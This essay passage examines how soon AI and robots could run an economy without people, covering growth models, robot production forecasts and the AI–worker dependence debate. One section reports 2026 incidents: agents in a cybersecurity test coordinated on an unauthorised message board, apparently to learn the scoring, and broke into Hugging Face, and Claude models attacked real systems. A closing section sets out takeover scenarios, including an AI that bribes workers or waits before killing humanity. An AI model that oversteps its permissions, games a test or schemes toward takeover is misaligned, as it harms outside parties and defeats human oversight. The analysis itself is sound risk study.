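g = 1/T − 1/L.

If T is 2 years and L is 10 years, the economy grows at 1/2 − 1/10 = 40% a year. With continuous growth, it doubles in ln(2)/0.4, or about 1.7 years.

| Time to rebuild its own value | How long parts last | Growth per year | Doubling time |
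|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 years | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 2 years | 3 years | 17% | 4.2 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 0% | Never |
| 2 years | 1 year | −50% | It halves every 1.4 years |

The machines would survive in every row except the last. An economy that replaced its worn-out parts would outlive us even if it never grew.

All of this assumes that the machines can make everything they need. Suppose instead that they depend on one kind of chip, made in factories that only people can run. If those factories can keep ten times the original number of machines in service, growth at 40% a year stops after ln(10)/0.4, or about 6 years. If everyone then died, the machines could not replace anything that wore out. Half of them would be gone in about 7 years and 99% in about 46. They might last longer by salvaging chips from broken machines, or fail within days if the power went off.

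### The industrial explosion and its critics

Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories that build more robots. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that this would start fairly gradually, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast machines could expand production, using American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and could therefore operate robots. If the machines reinvested everything they made, their output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The whole economy would take several years to double at first, because there would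 be few robots. But investors would have a strong incentive to add more, since a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, about six weeks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are the main critics of such forecasts. In their model, tasks are "weak links", so a huge amount of one can't make up for too little of another. In a simple case with two tasks, total output Y is given by

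1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂.

If output depends on two tasks, people doing 10 units of each might produce an output of 5. If AI then makes the first task unlimited, output rises only to 10, because people still have to do the second. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when the last tasks holding back output are automated.

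The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because Binder starts from the point at which AI can do everything, while Jones and Tonetti ask how long it would take to get there. Binder also argues that production could grow a lot despite the weak links. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

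That is a good argument about growth, but it also implies that the machines would still depend on people. After the 20-fold expansion, everyone would be working on the remaining task, and the machine economy would need all of them. Binder expects AI to have taken over that task by then. He may be right, but his tables can't show it because they record only what a chip factory buys, not what its technicians know.

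A machine economy could also become financially independent of workers before it could operate without them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses "breakaway" for the point at which income from machines can pay for further automation without workers' savings. Past that point, the owners of the machines might have all the money they needed and still depend on human technicians to repair equipment such as lithography machines.

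Other people think these forecasts are too slow. A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion* noted that fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days, and imagined engineered creatures that would multiply as flies do and then merge into large biological robots. Living things already make all their own parts without chip factories, so it would be rash to rule this out. But nobody knows how to build such a creature or get it to do industrial work such as mining.

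### How many people AI still needs

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, debated the timing in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it will exist within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

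They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects it is mostly their brains, which are improving fast. Lee thinks their bodies are a problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. Six years ago, he wrote about a simple delivery robot that seemed ready to appear on every pavement. It worked well, and the company behind it has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere.

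The other disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, because thousands of technicians each know which settings keep one particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it pays. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects from AI companies. She adds that more intelligent systems could relearn the rest by trial and error, though they would have to do so quickly if half of their machines were going to wear out in seven years.

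Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are now needed to keep the world's AI running. Lee thinks the number would stay in the tens of millions even if AI made all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions, because the jobs are scattered. If the machines need something from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra finds it plausible that only thousands would be needed.

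The number of workers the machines need matters because those workers would have to cooperate. Tens of millions of workers could stop the machines by staying at home. If AI needed only a thousand, it could bribe or threaten them, or perhaps ask for volunteers among the people who already want machines to replace us.

### Robots in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, though most of the robots could do little useful work. Industrial robot arms are far more useful, and companies make about 570,000 a year, but at the recent pace their production takes eight years to double.

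Most robot parts are plentiful. The scarcest are the precision gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb, and the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If a sudden improvement in robots caused a rush of demand at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. People would do much of the work, since making 10 million a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff.

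If factories made 6 million robots a year and each lasted five years, the workforce could be sustained at 30 million, which is within the range of Cotra's guess about how many people AI needs. If each lasted one year, the workforce would never exceed 6 million. So there might be enough robots by the mid-2030s, but the harder problem is whether they could do the work and last long enough.

### Agents that broke into outside systems

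Machines that could survive without people wouldn't necessarily act against people's wishes, but in 2026 some AI agents ignored the limits people had set for them. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

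Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that they weren't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) makes this less convincing as a partial excuse. When the institute replayed a similar case and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

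These agents pursued their tasks with too little regard for anyone who got in the way, but that is very different from trying to replace humanity. The Hugging Face agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, and a good score is of no use without someone to set the test. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, whereas an AI planning to replace people would have good reason to hide it. For the same reason, these cases can't prove that no AI will ever have such a plan. They also show that large numbers of agents can organise themselves without permission, which any such plan would probably require.

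An AI would also need much less ability to cause terrible harm than to survive without people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but speed up the risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Even if an AI were superhuman only at programming, someone could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

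### Five stories in which almost everyone dies

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts disasters that kill all or nearly all humans by who, if anyone, intends to kill. It includes a story for each kind, presented as a possibility to prevent rather than a forecast.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | Could the machines carry on afterwards? |
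|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve | Yes |
| States | Automated border defences escalate into a world war | Unclear |
| Companies | A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen | Probably, since robots already mine and build more robots |
| Individuals | Terrorists rehearse an attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | Unclear |
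| AI | AI systems win a war, build an economy that needs no people, and use the survivors as raw material | Yes |

The stories have short timelines. In one, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, which looks far too early given how little the robots of 2026 can do. The order of events is more useful than the dates. In the last story, the AI systems keep the surviving humans comfortable and entertained until the new economy is ready, and only then kill them. An AI that wanted to survive would have good reason to wait.

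People might therefore try to stay necessary, for example by letting only human technicians repair lithography machines. Competition between companies and countries would make such a rule hard to keep. The rule would also restrain only an AI that planned ahead and wanted to keep existing. The drones in the second story would fire without considering who would repair them.
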